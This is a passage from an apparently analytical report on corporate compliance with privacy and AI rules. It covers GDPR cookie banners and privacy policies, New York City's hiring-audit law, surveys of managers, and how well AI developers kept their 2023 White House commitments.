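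The researchers then tested whether the design of the pop-ups affected consent. They recruited 40 people in the United States, where real pop-ups would not interfere, and used a browser extension to show them different designs as they browsed normally. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the share of people who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. The effect was large, though the sample was small and most participants were young and well educated.

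A website therefore has a financial reason to hide the button. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that advertising prices fall by half without cookies. Suppose a site has 10 million visits a year, each worth one cent without tracking and two cents with it. If showing the button reduces consent by 22 percentage points, the site loses €22,000 a year. In July 2021 the French authority fined the newspaper site lefigaro.fr €50,000 over its cookies. The yearly chance of a fine that size would have to exceed 44% for the expected fine to outweigh the lost revenue.

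### A model of inspection

The decision rule treats the chance of detection as fixed, but regulators choose what to inspect and firms try to guess their choice. *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) models this as a game between a firm and a regulator.

The firm writes a privacy policy that must contain the required facts (disclosure) and be understandable to ordinary people (readability). The policy is worth *v* to the firm, and each requirement costs *k* to meet. If the regulator inspects for disclosure, it detects a breach with probability π<sub>d</sub>. If it inspects for readability, it detects a breach with a lower probability, π<sub>r</sub>, because an inspector can check facts against a list but may struggle to prove that a text is unclear. A firm caught breaching either requirement loses the whole value of its policy. The firm and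 the regulator choose at the same time.

Suppose *v* is 100, π<sub>d</sub> is 0.9 and π<sub>r</sub> is 0.6, and the regulator has enough staff to inspect for both requirements. The firm can then expect these payoffs:

| What the firm complies with | Chance of escaping a penalty | Payoff if *k* = 30 | Payoff if *k* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both requirements | 100% | 40 | 20 |
| Disclosure only | 40% | 28 | 24 |
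| Readability only | 10% | 7 | 6 |
| Neither | 4% | 4 | 4 |

At a cost of 30 the firm does best by meeting both requirements. At 40 it does better to disclose the facts and take its chances on readability. It meets both when *v* − 2*k* is greater than (1 − π<sub>r</sub>)(*v* − *k*), which simplifies to

**k < π<sub>r</sub>v / (1 + π<sub>r</sub>)**

In the example the dividing line is 37.5. It rises if inspectors get better at proving that a policy is unreadable.

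A regulator that can afford only one inspection per policy must choose at random whether to check disclosure or readability, because no predictable choice is stable. If it always checked disclosure, the firm would meet that requirement and ignore readability. The regulator would then want to check readability instead, and the firm would change its policy in response. With a cost of 30, the regulator checks readability 60% of the time, and the firm meets only one requirement, disclosure 60% of the time and readability 40%. More money for the regulator would raise compliance with both requirements to 100%, so compliance with the readability requirement would increase more.

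Ganglmair and colleagues use the model to predict that a new law will improve disclosure more than readability. They also predict that policies will be more readable at firms that expect close scrutiny and at firms whose regulator has more money.

The last prediction holds only for some compliance costs. If each requirement costs 40 in the example, the firm writes a readable policy 40% of the time under a poorly funded regulator but never under a well-funded one, because it then always chooses disclosure. The model also leaves out reputation. A company whose customers valued clear writing would have a reason to provide it even without inspections.

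### What German companies changed

Ganglmair and colleagues tested these predictions on 585,329 privacy policies that 75,683 German firms posted between 2014 and mid-2021. They measured disclosure by the number of topics in a policy and the number of words on subjects the law requires. Their main measure of readability was the German version of the Flesch score:

**180 − S − 58.5W**

Here *S* is the average number of words per sentence and *W* is the average number of syllables per word. Higher scores mean easier texts. A policy with 20 words per sentence and 2.1 syllables per word scores about 37, close to the average before the law.

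Disclosure rose sharply after May 2018. The researchers estimate that privacy policies covered about 50% more topics and gave almost 80% more space to the required information. Readability fell by about 4% on the Flesch score but improved by 0.4% on a second measure, which is based on long sentences and very long words. In a follow-up with 33 measures, *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2026) found that readability fell on 22 and rose on only seven. The German text of the GDPR is itself hard to read, with a Flesch score of 8.83.

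Adding legal information probably makes any policy harder to read, so the average decline is weak evidence that companies ignored the requirement. Differences between firms are a better test. In industries where the UK's privacy regulator had brought the most cases per firm before the GDPR, German firms' Flesch scores fell by 3.2%, compared with 4.5% in industries where it had brought none. This fits the prediction about scrutiny, if German regulators watch the same industries as British ones. But scores fell most, by 4.8%, in industries with a medium number of cases, so the decline did not shrink steadily as cases increased.

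The evidence on funding is even weaker. In 2018, state authorities' budgets ranged from about €5 to €44 for each firm they supervised. The researchers estimate that moving from the bottom of that range to the top would reduce the fall in the Flesch score from about 4% to a little over 3%. This effect is significant only at the 10% level, and there is no clear effect on the second readability measure.

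The states at either extreme also do not fit the explanation well. Gambato and colleagues report that readability fell almost twice as much in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, in the north-east, as in Rhineland-Palatinate, in the south-west. Yet authorities in the north-east generally have more money. They also report that readability fell in all 16 states, so better funding at most limited the decline.

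Companies' starting points made a larger difference. Those with the least readable policies before the law improved their readability scores by about 2%, while those with the most readable policies saw theirs fall by about 10%. Ganglmair and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the law worked on the firms that most needed to change, and they found no general drift towards the average. Companies may instead have copied similar legal paragraphs into their policies, which would make a clear policy harder to read and a very unclear one slightly easier, even if no company was trying to improve readability.

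A precise standard, such as the minimum Flesch score Texas requires for insurance contracts, might have made readability easier to enforce. Gambato and colleagues calculate that fewer than 30% of German privacy policies would pass an equivalent test. However, a company can raise its score by shortening its sentences without making them clearer, so such a standard might produce another form of symbolic compliance.

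### Six years of cookie banners

The early studies could not show whether companies' compliance would improve once regulators began to issue fines. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) examined this by reconstructing archived pages from 11,364 websites in 30 European countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that showed a cookie banner throughout, the share offering both an "accept" and a "reject" button rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. The two largest shifts came in 2022 and 2024, years after the rush to comply when the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

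The first of these followed fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Meta, the owner of Facebook. The French authority imposed them on 31 December 2021 because the companies' sites made it harder to reject cookies than to accept them. Reject buttons then spread quickly on French websites, with one jump by March 2022 and another by September, after Google had announced a new banner. Dimova and colleagues saw no similar increase after the authority published recommendations in 2020, or after its grace period ended in March 2021. Like OSHA's press releases, the French ruling seems to have changed the behaviour of companies that it did not name.

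Banners had more reject buttons in countries whose authorities had published guidelines on them. The correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.42 for the number of enforcement cases. These figures do not show whether the guidelines and enforcement came before the buttons, and countries where people care more about privacy may have both stricter officials and more careful companies.

Some countries had relatively high shares of banners with a reject option despite little visible enforcement. Denmark had the highest share in 2024, at 61%, but the researchers list no fines there. Slovakia reached 43% without any recorded cases or guidelines, perhaps because websites there copied banners designed for stricter countries. If so, a comparison between countries would understate the effect of enforcement.

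Private campaigners also made the legal threat more credible. In May 2021, the Austrian privacy group noyb took action against 500 websites that used banners from OneTrust, a large consent-software company, contacting the owners before filing formal complaints. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed their problems. Among OneTrust banners in the study, the share with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. Noyb could not issue fines, but it raised *p*<sub>F</sub>, the chance that a regulator would act, by finding the violations itself and offering owners a way to avoid a complaint.

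Nouwens and colleagues had suggested that regulators focus on the software vendors, since a handful of them supply so many sites. Dimova and colleagues found that vendors had contributed little so far, and concluded that website owners made most of the changes. Banners with and without vendor software improved at similar times, and no major vendor's customers all switched at once, as they would have if the vendor had imposed a new design. In 2024, 55% of banners from the vendor Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 27% of banners that websites had built themselves, but this may be because more careful owners choose Cookiebot. Since regulators had mostly pursued owners, these findings do not show how vendors would respond if regulators pursued them too.

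The study's software found only about half of the banners that the researchers found by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. One author works for the French authority, whose penalties the study credits with much of the improvement. Sites with a reject button may still track people who click on it. The researchers consider fear of fines, damage to reputation and growing awareness of privacy as possible motives but do not separate their effects. Even so, the timing in France suggests that enforcement mattered more, because public concern about privacy probably did not jump in the first months of 2022.

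### Less data and fewer outside vendors

Banners are only a visible part of a website. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) examines what companies did internally, using a large cloud-computing provider's records of how much data each company stored and how much computing power it used each month from 2015 to 2021. It compares companies operating only in the EU with similar companies operating only in the United States, which largely avoids the problem that the GDPR also binds many foreign firms.

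Two years after the law took effect, the EU companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than if they had followed the American trend. The effect grew over time, and a chart of earlier results in NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* shows the storage gap still widening after seven quarters.

The effect does not seem to come from European companies moving their data to another provider or to their own machines. Demirer and colleagues found similar results when they excluded companies that used several cloud providers, and when they looked only at start-ups, which tend to have no machines of their own. They also found the effect in manufacturing and among companies that did not use the provider's web services, so cookie rules can't explain all of it.

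The Cambridge Analytica scandal could also have made companies more cautious at the time. In March 2018, journalists revealed that the consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. But the story was news in both Europe and America, so the comparison with American companies should remove most of its effect. The remaining difference is good evidence that a legal mandate changed conduct, even though regulators were issuing few fines.

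The law probably had this effect because it made data more expensive to keep. A company has to secure the data it stores, keep records about it and find it when customers ask for a copy or a deletion. Demirer and colleagues estimate that these duties raised the cost of data by 22% on average. A company that deletes old files avoids some of this cost, whereas a website that adds a reject button loses advertising revenue. The same law can therefore change one practice without much enforcement and leave another almost untouched for years. It is unclear how much storing less data protected people, because the provider's records do not show whether companies deleted sensitive files or harmless ones.

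Firms can return to their earlier practices when pressure does not last, as websites' use of outside vendors shows. These vendors supply advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, and usually receive personal data in return. Johnson and colleagues followed more than 27,000 leading websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) and found that they used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors one week after the deadline. According to the working paper version, three-quarters of this fall came within two days of the deadline. By the end of 2018, vendor use had returned to its earlier level.

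Despite the recovery, the law may have had a lasting effect, because vendor use had been growing for years and might have grown further without it. The study had no clean comparison group to test this. But the results for advertising vendors, which regulators criticised most, suggest that scrutiny mattered. Websites cut their use of these vendors by 24% at first, and use was still 6% below its old level at the end of the year.

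Degeling and colleagues found no significant change in tracking over the same months, but they counted only the services that a standard ad blocker would stop. They also compared January with June, so growth in the spring could have hidden a sudden fall in May.

The size of the possible fine seems to have mattered too. Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than websites with a large share or none. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A company that earns €1 billion, but only €20 million of it in Europe, risks a fine of up to two years of its European sales and gives up little by being cautious there. Reputation does not explain this pattern well, since a company with few European customers has less to lose from their disapproval.

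When websites cut vendors, they were more likely to keep well-known ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated in the first week, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Using fewer vendors therefore did not necessarily mean that less information about visitors left the site.

### What privacy officers said

The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan give reputation a larger role in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed nine chief privacy officers in the United States whom other specialists had named as leaders in their field. The country had no general privacy law like the GDPR, but the officers described programmes that went well beyond what the law required. They said they tried to meet consumers' expectations because a company that surprised its customers could lose their trust even if it had followed its own privacy policy.

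The officers also gave much of the credit to the Federal Trade Commission. No statute lists which uses of data the commission can treat as unfair, so the officers could not just complete a checklist. They watched the commission's cases against other companies and tried to anticipate the next one. They also mentioned state laws that require companies to tell people when their data have leaked. Such laws raise *p*<sub>R</sub> because they make public a failure that a company could have hidden.

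In their account, consumers' expectations mattered partly because the commission could punish companies for disappointing consumers, so reputation did not work alone. For their later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan added interviews in four European countries. They found the most ambitious privacy programmes in the United States and Germany, whose laws were very different. This suggests that the text of a law matters less than how companies and regulators apply it.

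The interviews seem to contradict the German study, in which companies neglected the vague rule and followed the precise one. The inspection model can reconcile them, because a law can be vague in two ways. If nobody can say whether a text is readable, inspectors struggle to prove a breach, so π<sub>r</sub> is low and the firm takes the risk. But if a firm does not know which of its practices the regulator will examine next, it cannot safely neglect any of them. In the example above, where each requirement costs 20 to meet, even a regulator that can make only one inspection gets the firm to meet both, provided the firm cannot predict which one the regulator will check. The officers were describing this second kind of uncertainty, which influenced them because they expected the commission to act.

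Interviews cannot show how common such behaviour is. Bamberger and Mulligan chose people with excellent reputations, and companies with careless privacy practices may have faced the same regulator and customers. The officers also had reasons to prefer this explanation, since a vague law that requires constant judgement makes an experienced privacy officer more valuable, and concern for customers sounds better than fear of a penalty. The researchers recorded what the officers said but did not measure how much data their companies collected or whether customers suffered less harm.

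The GDPR studies measure conduct, or come closer to it, and they give less support to the idea that reputational pressure alone changes what firms do. Websites needed their visitors' trust as much in 2018 as in 2022, yet at first fewer than 3% of those with banners offered a clear way to refuse. Most visitors can't see which companies receive their data, so they have little chance to punish a site for sharing it. Nine officers at companies with valuable brands may have felt a pressure that the owner of an ordinary website did not.

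## Companies that use AI: New York's hiring law and managers' stated motives

Most companies that use AI buy it from someone else. An employer may rent software that ranks job applications without knowing how the developer trained it. New York City has regulated this kind of software since July 2023, so researchers can check how employers responded. Other researchers have asked managers what they think of AI regulation and what their companies gain from managing AI risks. We can compare those answers with what companies do.

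### A yearly audit for hiring software

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor to check the tool every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

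The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group:

**impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group**

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and courts can find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.8 or find none when it is below.

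Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing the result, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The city therefore relied on others to react. Job seekers could avoid employers with unfair tools, federal regulators could investigate those employers, and employers could ask for better software. The law was meant to raise *p*<sub>R</sub>, the decision rule's term for the chance that the public learns of a failure and responds.

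### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

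The sample was not typical of the city's employers. Most of the sampled employers had hired Cornell graduates or offered leading internships, and the list the researchers drew from included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. This probably raised the share with an audit. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

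The documents were hard to find even when employers had posted them. Some employers put them in a website's footer, others among the careers FAQs or in a downloadable file. Students looking for an audit clicked through 19 pages on average, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were. A job seeker who spends less time looking has little chance of learning that an employer's tool is biased, so the employer has little reason to fear how job seekers will respond. When OSHA publicised safety violations, by contrast, it named the workplace and sent the news to local media.

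More audits appeared over the following year. Gerchick and colleagues searched until early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications. However, the law may not cover much of this software.

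In their pilot study, Wright and colleagues found 14 audits from employers and five from software vendors, even though the law applies only to employers and employment agencies. A vendor may publish an audit to win customers, which looks like market pressure, but its customers may want one only because the city requires it.

### Why silence is not a violation

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders usually cannot check. Wright and colleagues therefore do not conclude from the low numbers that employers ignored the law.

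The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

- It relies on the tool's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other factor.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion it had reached in another way.

Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decision, an interview 35% and references 25%. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer keeps the score's weight at 40% but raises the interview to 40% and lowers references to 20%, it no longer has to audit the tool, provided it never uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

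Employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but a covered employer without an audit could not have said otherwise without admitting a violation. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may believe its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit it has decided not to publish, have told applicants by email or post, or have hidden the documents deep in its website.

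The 14 audits among employers with New York jobs could therefore reflect either high or low compliance. If the law applied to 20 of the 267 employers, 70% of those covered had posted an audit. If it applied to 200, only 7% had. Counting audits can show how common the practice is, but not what share of covered employers obeyed the law.

### How the city enforced the law

A regulator could have demanded the information that students lacked, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied on complaints. Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published their study. Job seekers were unlikely to complain because they could rarely tell whether an employer was using a covered tool.

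In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's public hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports the findings.

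The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Department staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department kept incomplete records and did little to look for violations itself.

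These findings allow a rough estimate of the legal risk. If a phone complaint had a 25% chance of reaching the department, and the department then recognised one problem in 17, the complaint had about a 1.5% chance of leading to a finding. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, so the expected fine was about $8,000. The true chance of detection may have been higher, since the comptroller's 17 problems were only potential violations. But the estimate assumes that someone complained, which few people seem to have done.

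In the inspection model used to study the GDPR, firms neglected the requirement that inspectors found harder to prove. It should be easy to check whether an employer's website contains an audit, but whether the employer needs one depends on how its staff make decisions. The city defined the duty precisely but was vague about when it applied, so an employer could avoid the duty by claiming that it didn't apply.

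### When publishing is riskier than silence

An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives applicants and regulators evidence they could use in a discrimination case. Federal officials would normally learn such a figure only by investigating a complaint. Publishing the ratio under Local Law 144 does not protect an employer from liability under other laws.

Suppose an audit gives a ratio of 0.7, and publishing it would raise the chance of a $2 million discrimination claim by four percentage points. Publishing would then add $80,000 to the employer's expected losses, ten times the expected fine for not publishing. Publishing would be cheaper only if the chance of a full year's maximum fine exceeded about 15%.

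Wright and colleagues argue that discrimination cases can cost much more than the city's fines, but the settlement they cite is weak evidence for this. iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose system had automatically rejected older applicants, paid $365,000 in 2023, which is less than a year of city fines at the maximum rate. Still, the city was so unlikely to impose those fines that a smaller penalty under federal law could be the greater threat.

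The published results fit this explanation. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the audits, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who worked in auditing said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with low ratios in two areas but removed it before the students began their search.

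Highly selective publication could produce such results even if many tools were biased. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the tools pass. If all 50 employers with a passing tool publish their audits, but only two of the others do, 96% of the published audits will show a pass. The evidence does not prove that this happened. Developers may have adjusted their tools to reach 0.8, which would be a real change in conduct, and the employer that removed its audit may have stopped using the tool.

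Even a published passing ratio may be misleading. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits lacked data on some applicants' sex or race, and that counting those applicants could often push a tool's ratio below 0.8. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, so the women's selection rate is 0.84 times the men's. Another 50 applicants do not state their sex, and ten of them advance. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 52 out of 150, or about 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.69.

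Early news reports nevertheless said the law made companies prove their software was free of bias. An employer could therefore gain a reputation for fairness from an audit that could not show the software was fair. This resembles the Responsible Care label, except that employers had to pay an outside auditor.

### Stricter enforcement in 2026

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train its staff, write down its procedures, and interview employers or watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It could learn from the interviews and demonstrations how much weight an employer gives to a tool's score, which it cannot learn from a website.

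In January 2026, the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, put Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, in charge of the department. The first priorities were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By October, Levine had outlined an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

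The department also has more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools, along with their pricing models and customer-service chatbots. DLA Piper had given similar advice in January and also suggested that employers have lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings out of court. Stricter enforcement may therefore lead companies to examine their tools more carefully without telling the public what they find. Both law firms sell this kind of help, so their warnings are weak evidence of how worried employers are.

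New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has required notices about AI and also prohibited its discriminatory use in employment decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An employer in Illinois therefore can't comply merely by publishing a bad result.

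Wright's and Gerchick's searches ended before the department changed, so they don't show how employers have responded. A new search could test the effect of enforcement. If many more employers had posted audits since 2024, while the duty and the maximum fine stayed the same, a greater fear of detection would be a likely reason, though the growing use of hiring software could also have contributed.

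### An experiment with managers

Employers can also respond to a law by giving up the tool it regulates. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Dropping a tool can make financial sense even if it would pass its audit. If a tool saves an employer $30,000 a year on hiring in New York, but the audit and legal advice cost $40,000, the employer saves money by dropping it.

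In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) found a similar response in a randomised experiment with more than a thousand US managers. They showed managers information about different AI regulations and asked about their plans for adopting AI, hiring staff and dividing their budgets. Because the information was assigned at random, it probably caused the differences between the groups' answers.

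The regulations included both existing and proposed rules. According to a column on the experiment published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they included the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a general bill introduced in Congress in April 2019, and a California privacy law due to take effect in 2020. Others came from the federal agencies responsible for medicines, road safety and consumer protection. Many managers were therefore reacting to rules that did not yet bind them, so the experiment tests whether managers respond to regulation they anticipate.

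Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* describes a study that asked about five ethical issues: jobs, bias, safety, privacy and transparency. Larsen reports there that managers who read about regulation gave more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, but were less willing to adopt AI. The team later published the study as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022).

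This is good evidence that the prospect of a legal mandate can change what managers say they intend to do, but they may act differently later. A manager who has just read about a privacy law may rate privacy as important because the text reminded them of it, or because the researchers seem to expect that answer. The effect may have disappeared weeks later, when a vendor offers a cheap product.

The experiment also varied only information about regulation, so it can't show whether law has more influence than reputation. To compare them, researchers could show some managers a new law and others a news story about a company that lost customers after its AI caused harm. They would then need to check which group's companies tested or audited more of their systems.

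It is also unclear whether adopting less AI reduces harm. An employer that gives up a biased hiring tool may go back to human interviewers who are more biased. Wright and colleagues point out that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers, so applicants have nothing to compare the audits with.

### What companies say they gain

*Responsible AI Management*, by Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz, reports a survey of US companies that used AI. Their team at Ohio State University ran the survey between February and July 2023. They asked about the companies' existing practices across 14 activities, from writing ethical principles to measuring results, and what value the companies gained from them.

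Sixty-eight percent of respondents said responsible AI management was important or extremely important to their company, but only 29% said the company had put it into practice to a large or very large extent. About 63% described the process for making ethical decisions about AI as ad hoc rather than systematic.

Respondents rated improved product quality as the greatest benefit, ahead of competitive advantage, a reputation for trustworthiness, and lower legal and regulatory risk. In the decision rule, product quality counts mainly toward *B*, the direct benefit of a practice, while trust counts toward *R* and legal risk toward *F*. The managers' answers therefore suggest that many of these practices would pay for themselves, as Ganapini and Butalid argue. But the differences were small, and the researchers warn against firm conclusions.

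Within the legal category, respondents saw more value in preparing for future regulation than in making it less likely. This fits the idea that companies adopt responsible practices because they expect regulation. It gives less support to the idea that they do so to prevent regulation, though managers may be reluctant to admit to that motive.

The main benefit a company reports from a practice may differ from its reason for adopting it. For example, a bank may start testing its AI because it fears a regulator, discover that testing also finds costly errors, and then name product quality as the main benefit. A researcher who asks only about current benefits would miss the bank's original motive.

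### Comparing the answers with conduct

Companies' reported activities suggest a legal motive more than their answers about value do. The most common activity, reported by 94%, was tracking laws and policies that could affect their use of AI. Only 25% measured how well they were managing AI responsibly, and 19% considered this when assessing employees. A company that mainly wanted better products would have good reason to measure whether its efforts were working. Without such measurements, it is also hard to know how much value those efforts create.

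Tracking the law takes little effort, however, and the respondents were unusually likely to do it. The researchers recruited mainly through organisations for privacy professionals, many of whom follow new laws as part of their job. If they had surveyed software engineers at the same companies, product testing might have come first.

The common activities also mostly involved writing documents or setting up internal bodies. About 59% of companies had ethical principles, 56% an internal committee and 53% internal policies, but only 37% gave staff targeted training. Just 27% required suppliers or partners to follow specified policies, which matters for companies that buy AI because the supplier often holds the data they need to test a product. Only 13% had an external advisory board, which is a weaker check than third-party verification.

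One professional association emailed the survey to 35,000 people and other groups also distributed it, but the researchers received only 75 usable responses, a rate of at most about 0.2%. Almost 80% of respondents worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and 45% worked in information technology. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that companies with more developed programmes may have been more likely to answer.

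Differences in willingness to answer could distort the results. If 10% of the people contacted work at companies with a serious programme and are ten times as likely to reply as the others, they would provide 53% of the replies. Serious programmes would then seem more than five times as common as they are.

A larger sample would reduce random error, but it would not correct the bias that arises if careless companies avoid a survey or managers exaggerate. If 75 people were a random sample, a result of 29% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 885 people, the margin would be about 3 points. Kislaya Prasad of the University of Maryland surveyed 885 US executives and middle managers, according to Architecture & Governance's *U.S. Business Leaders Address AI Impact and Regulation Sentiments in Recent Survey*, and found both concern about and support for AI adoption and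 governance.

The Ohio State survey contains a sign of such exaggeration. About 14% of respondents said their company's programme did not exist or had not started, yet no respondent reported getting no value from it. Some of these companies may have benefited from informal practices. Other respondents may have given the answer that made their employer, or their own work, look good. The survey's anonymity should have reduced this temptation, but many of the privacy officers who responded managed responsible AI themselves, so they were rating the value of their own job. Cisco, a technology company, funded the research through an unrestricted gift, and the researchers call for more work to confirm the benefits.

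New York's audits have the opposite weakness. They are public and concern real tools, but they don't show why an employer did or didn't publish one. Neither kind of evidence alone can show which pressure led a company to act. A stronger study would ask managers about their motives, then follow their companies to see which ones tested their tools, published poor results and stopped using the tools that failed.

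## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

Unlike anonymous managers' survey answers, the public promises of leading AI developers can be checked against what each company did. Sixteen companies gave the White House the same eight commitments in 2023 and 2024, and six signed a shorter accord in September 2026. Neither pledge carries a legal penalty, so they offer some evidence of what companies do when reputation is the main pressure on them.

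### Eight commitments and three rounds of signing

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They agreed to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores every company on each one.

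| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities and misuse, inside and outside the company | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
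| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to major problems and support public education | 3 | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model as powerful as GPT-4 and the pledge would not apply to it. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best one, so it also applied to developers that were behind the leaders.

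### How the researchers scored the companies

The White House did not define what a company had to do to keep each commitment. Wang and colleagues therefore took phrases from the text and wrote a test for each. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety" teams, which handle misuse of their products. Only Google and Inflection earned this point, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act.

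The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the scores depended a lot on how each scorer read vague promises.

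A company's total is its points divided by 30. OpenAI came first with 25 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%). Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the latest dated version, from October 2025, and as 53% in another version, which contains conflicting scores for Palantir and Scale AI that could account for the difference.

Both versions report an average score of 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. One table in the undated version gives 23% because it shows Palantir with all three points, but the text lists Palantir among the companies with none. The 17% figure is consistent with the 11 zeros.

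Other scores are higher than the companies' conduct justifies. Half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, yet they received all four points for labelling such content. Every company also received one point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and another for describing what its models could do. A company that made no audio or image models therefore received six points, or 20%, for doing very little. Without the labelling commitment, the average for all 16 companies falls to about 47%.

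### Which promises companies kept

All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic reported red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) that covered every risk named in the pledge. They were also the only ones with agreements that let the government test their models. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights.

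The decision rule explains much of this pattern. A company describes its model's capabilities because buyers want to know them, so the direct benefit *B* exceeds the cost even without a pledge. The pledge adds little pressure to protect weights, because outsiders can rarely see poor security, though they can see when a report is missing.

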